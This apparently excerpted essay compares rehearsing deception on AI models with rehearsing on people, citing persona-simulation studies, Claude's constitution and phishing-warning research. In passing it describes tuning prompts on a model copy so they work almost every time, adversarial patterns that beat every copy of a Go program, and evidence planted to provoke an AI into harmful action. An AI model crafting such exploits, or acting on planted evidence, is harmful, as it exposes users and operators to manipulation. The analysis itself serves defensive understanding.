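The closest thing to a private copy of a person is a language model given a lot of information about them. In 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, gave the transcripts to a language model, and had it answer survey questions as each person would. On the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, the simulations matched about 69% of their subjects' answers. The subjects matched only 81% of their own answers when they retook the survey two weeks later, so the simulations were about 85%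 as accurate as the people themselves. Simulations based only on facts such as age, sex and race were about 71% as accurate, so the interviews account for only about 14 of the 85 percentage points.

In 2025, Olivier Toubia and colleagues found a smaller benefit in 19 experiments with simulations built from detailed questionnaires. The simulations predicted individual answers with about 75% accuracy, but so did simulations using only demographic facts. The correlation between simulated and real answers was only about 0.2. The detailed information improved this correlation, so the simulations captured something about how each person differed from others.

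An attacker could reset a language model's simulation of a person, try thousands of messages on it and read its word probabilities. But the internal values would belong to the model, not to the person, and the answers would often be wrong. If a con depends on five reactions and the simulation predicts each correctly 69% of the time, all five predictions will be right only 16% of the time. A skilled con artist would adapt when the target did something unexpected, so the simulation would be more useful for choosing an opening than for rehearsing the whole conversation.

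Survey answers may also be a poor guide to how someone behaves under pressure, and neither project tested deception. Few people would give a stranger a two-hour interview, but an attacker might use stolen emails or years of public posts. For now, a simulation seems to be a better surrogate for the target than a typical member of the public would be, but it is far from an exact copy.

### One answer for everyone who asks

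*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its model Claude to behave, says that Claude's position differs from a person's in that its decisions about how to respond are "more like policies than individual choices". It suggests imagining 1,000 people sending the same message. If the message asks which household chemicals make a dangerous gas when mixed, most of the senders are probably curious or worried about safety, so Claude should tell them what to keep apart. For some tasks the potential harm is so great that Claude should refuse even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer.

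A bank clerk can consider the customer's voice, history and behaviour. Claude often has only the text, so an attacker who writes exactly what an honest user would write should get the same answer. It can help if Claude treats its answer as a policy for everyone who might send that message, including dishonest people. But a mistake in the policy then benefits everyone who finds the wording that exploits it.

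Askell and colleagues also advise Claude against drastic independent action if it finds apparent evidence of a crime during a task, partly because it can't always check claims, gather more information, take time to think or consult trusted colleagues. Someone may have planted the evidence to provoke a harmful response, and this is hard to detect from within one conversation. Because so many instances of Claude are running, the same error can recur across conversations. A human employee who misjudges the evidence usually makes one mistake, and a colleague may catch it before the employee acts.

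Most of these limits come from how companies currently use the model. Askell and colleagues expect to give Claude more freedom as tools improve for sharing context, checking claims and communicating. An operator can already give an agent some of the protection a clerk gets from colleagues by letting it look up a supplier's bank details in a trusted database or ask a person before it pays.

### What being unique protects

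Being unique protects people most when an attacker must fool one particular person on the first attempt. The best of the hospital's ten emails worked on 31% of recipients, while a prompt tuned on a copy of a model can work nearly every time. Uniqueness also makes one message unlikely to fool everybody, whereas the pattern that beat the Go program could work against any copy of it. It protects a large group much less when the attacker needs only one victim.

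Memory protects people less than it seems to, at least after mistakes that had no consequences. It works better when people share what they remember, since one employee's report can protect colleagues who haven't seen the email. Warnings don't rely on memory. In Lain and colleagues' study, employees without warnings clicked 3,964 times, compared with 1,427 for those who saw a short warning above each test email and 1,289 for those who saw a detailed one.

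Institutions often make people more alike, and therefore more predictable. If a bank gives every clerk the same procedure for large transfers, a criminal who learns the procedure at one branch can use that knowledge at another. The procedure can still make the bank safer if it requires a second signature or a call to a number already on file, because the criminal then has to defeat a check that doesn't depend on the first clerk's judgement.

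Rehearsing on real people also creates witnesses who might warn others or call the police after a failed attempt, which practising on a downloaded model does not. The threat of arrest is weak when scammers work from another country under the protection of local officials, as many romance-baiting operations do. But these operations still have to house and feed hundreds of workers in buildings that the police can raid, whereas someone practising on a downloaded model needs only the hardware to run it.
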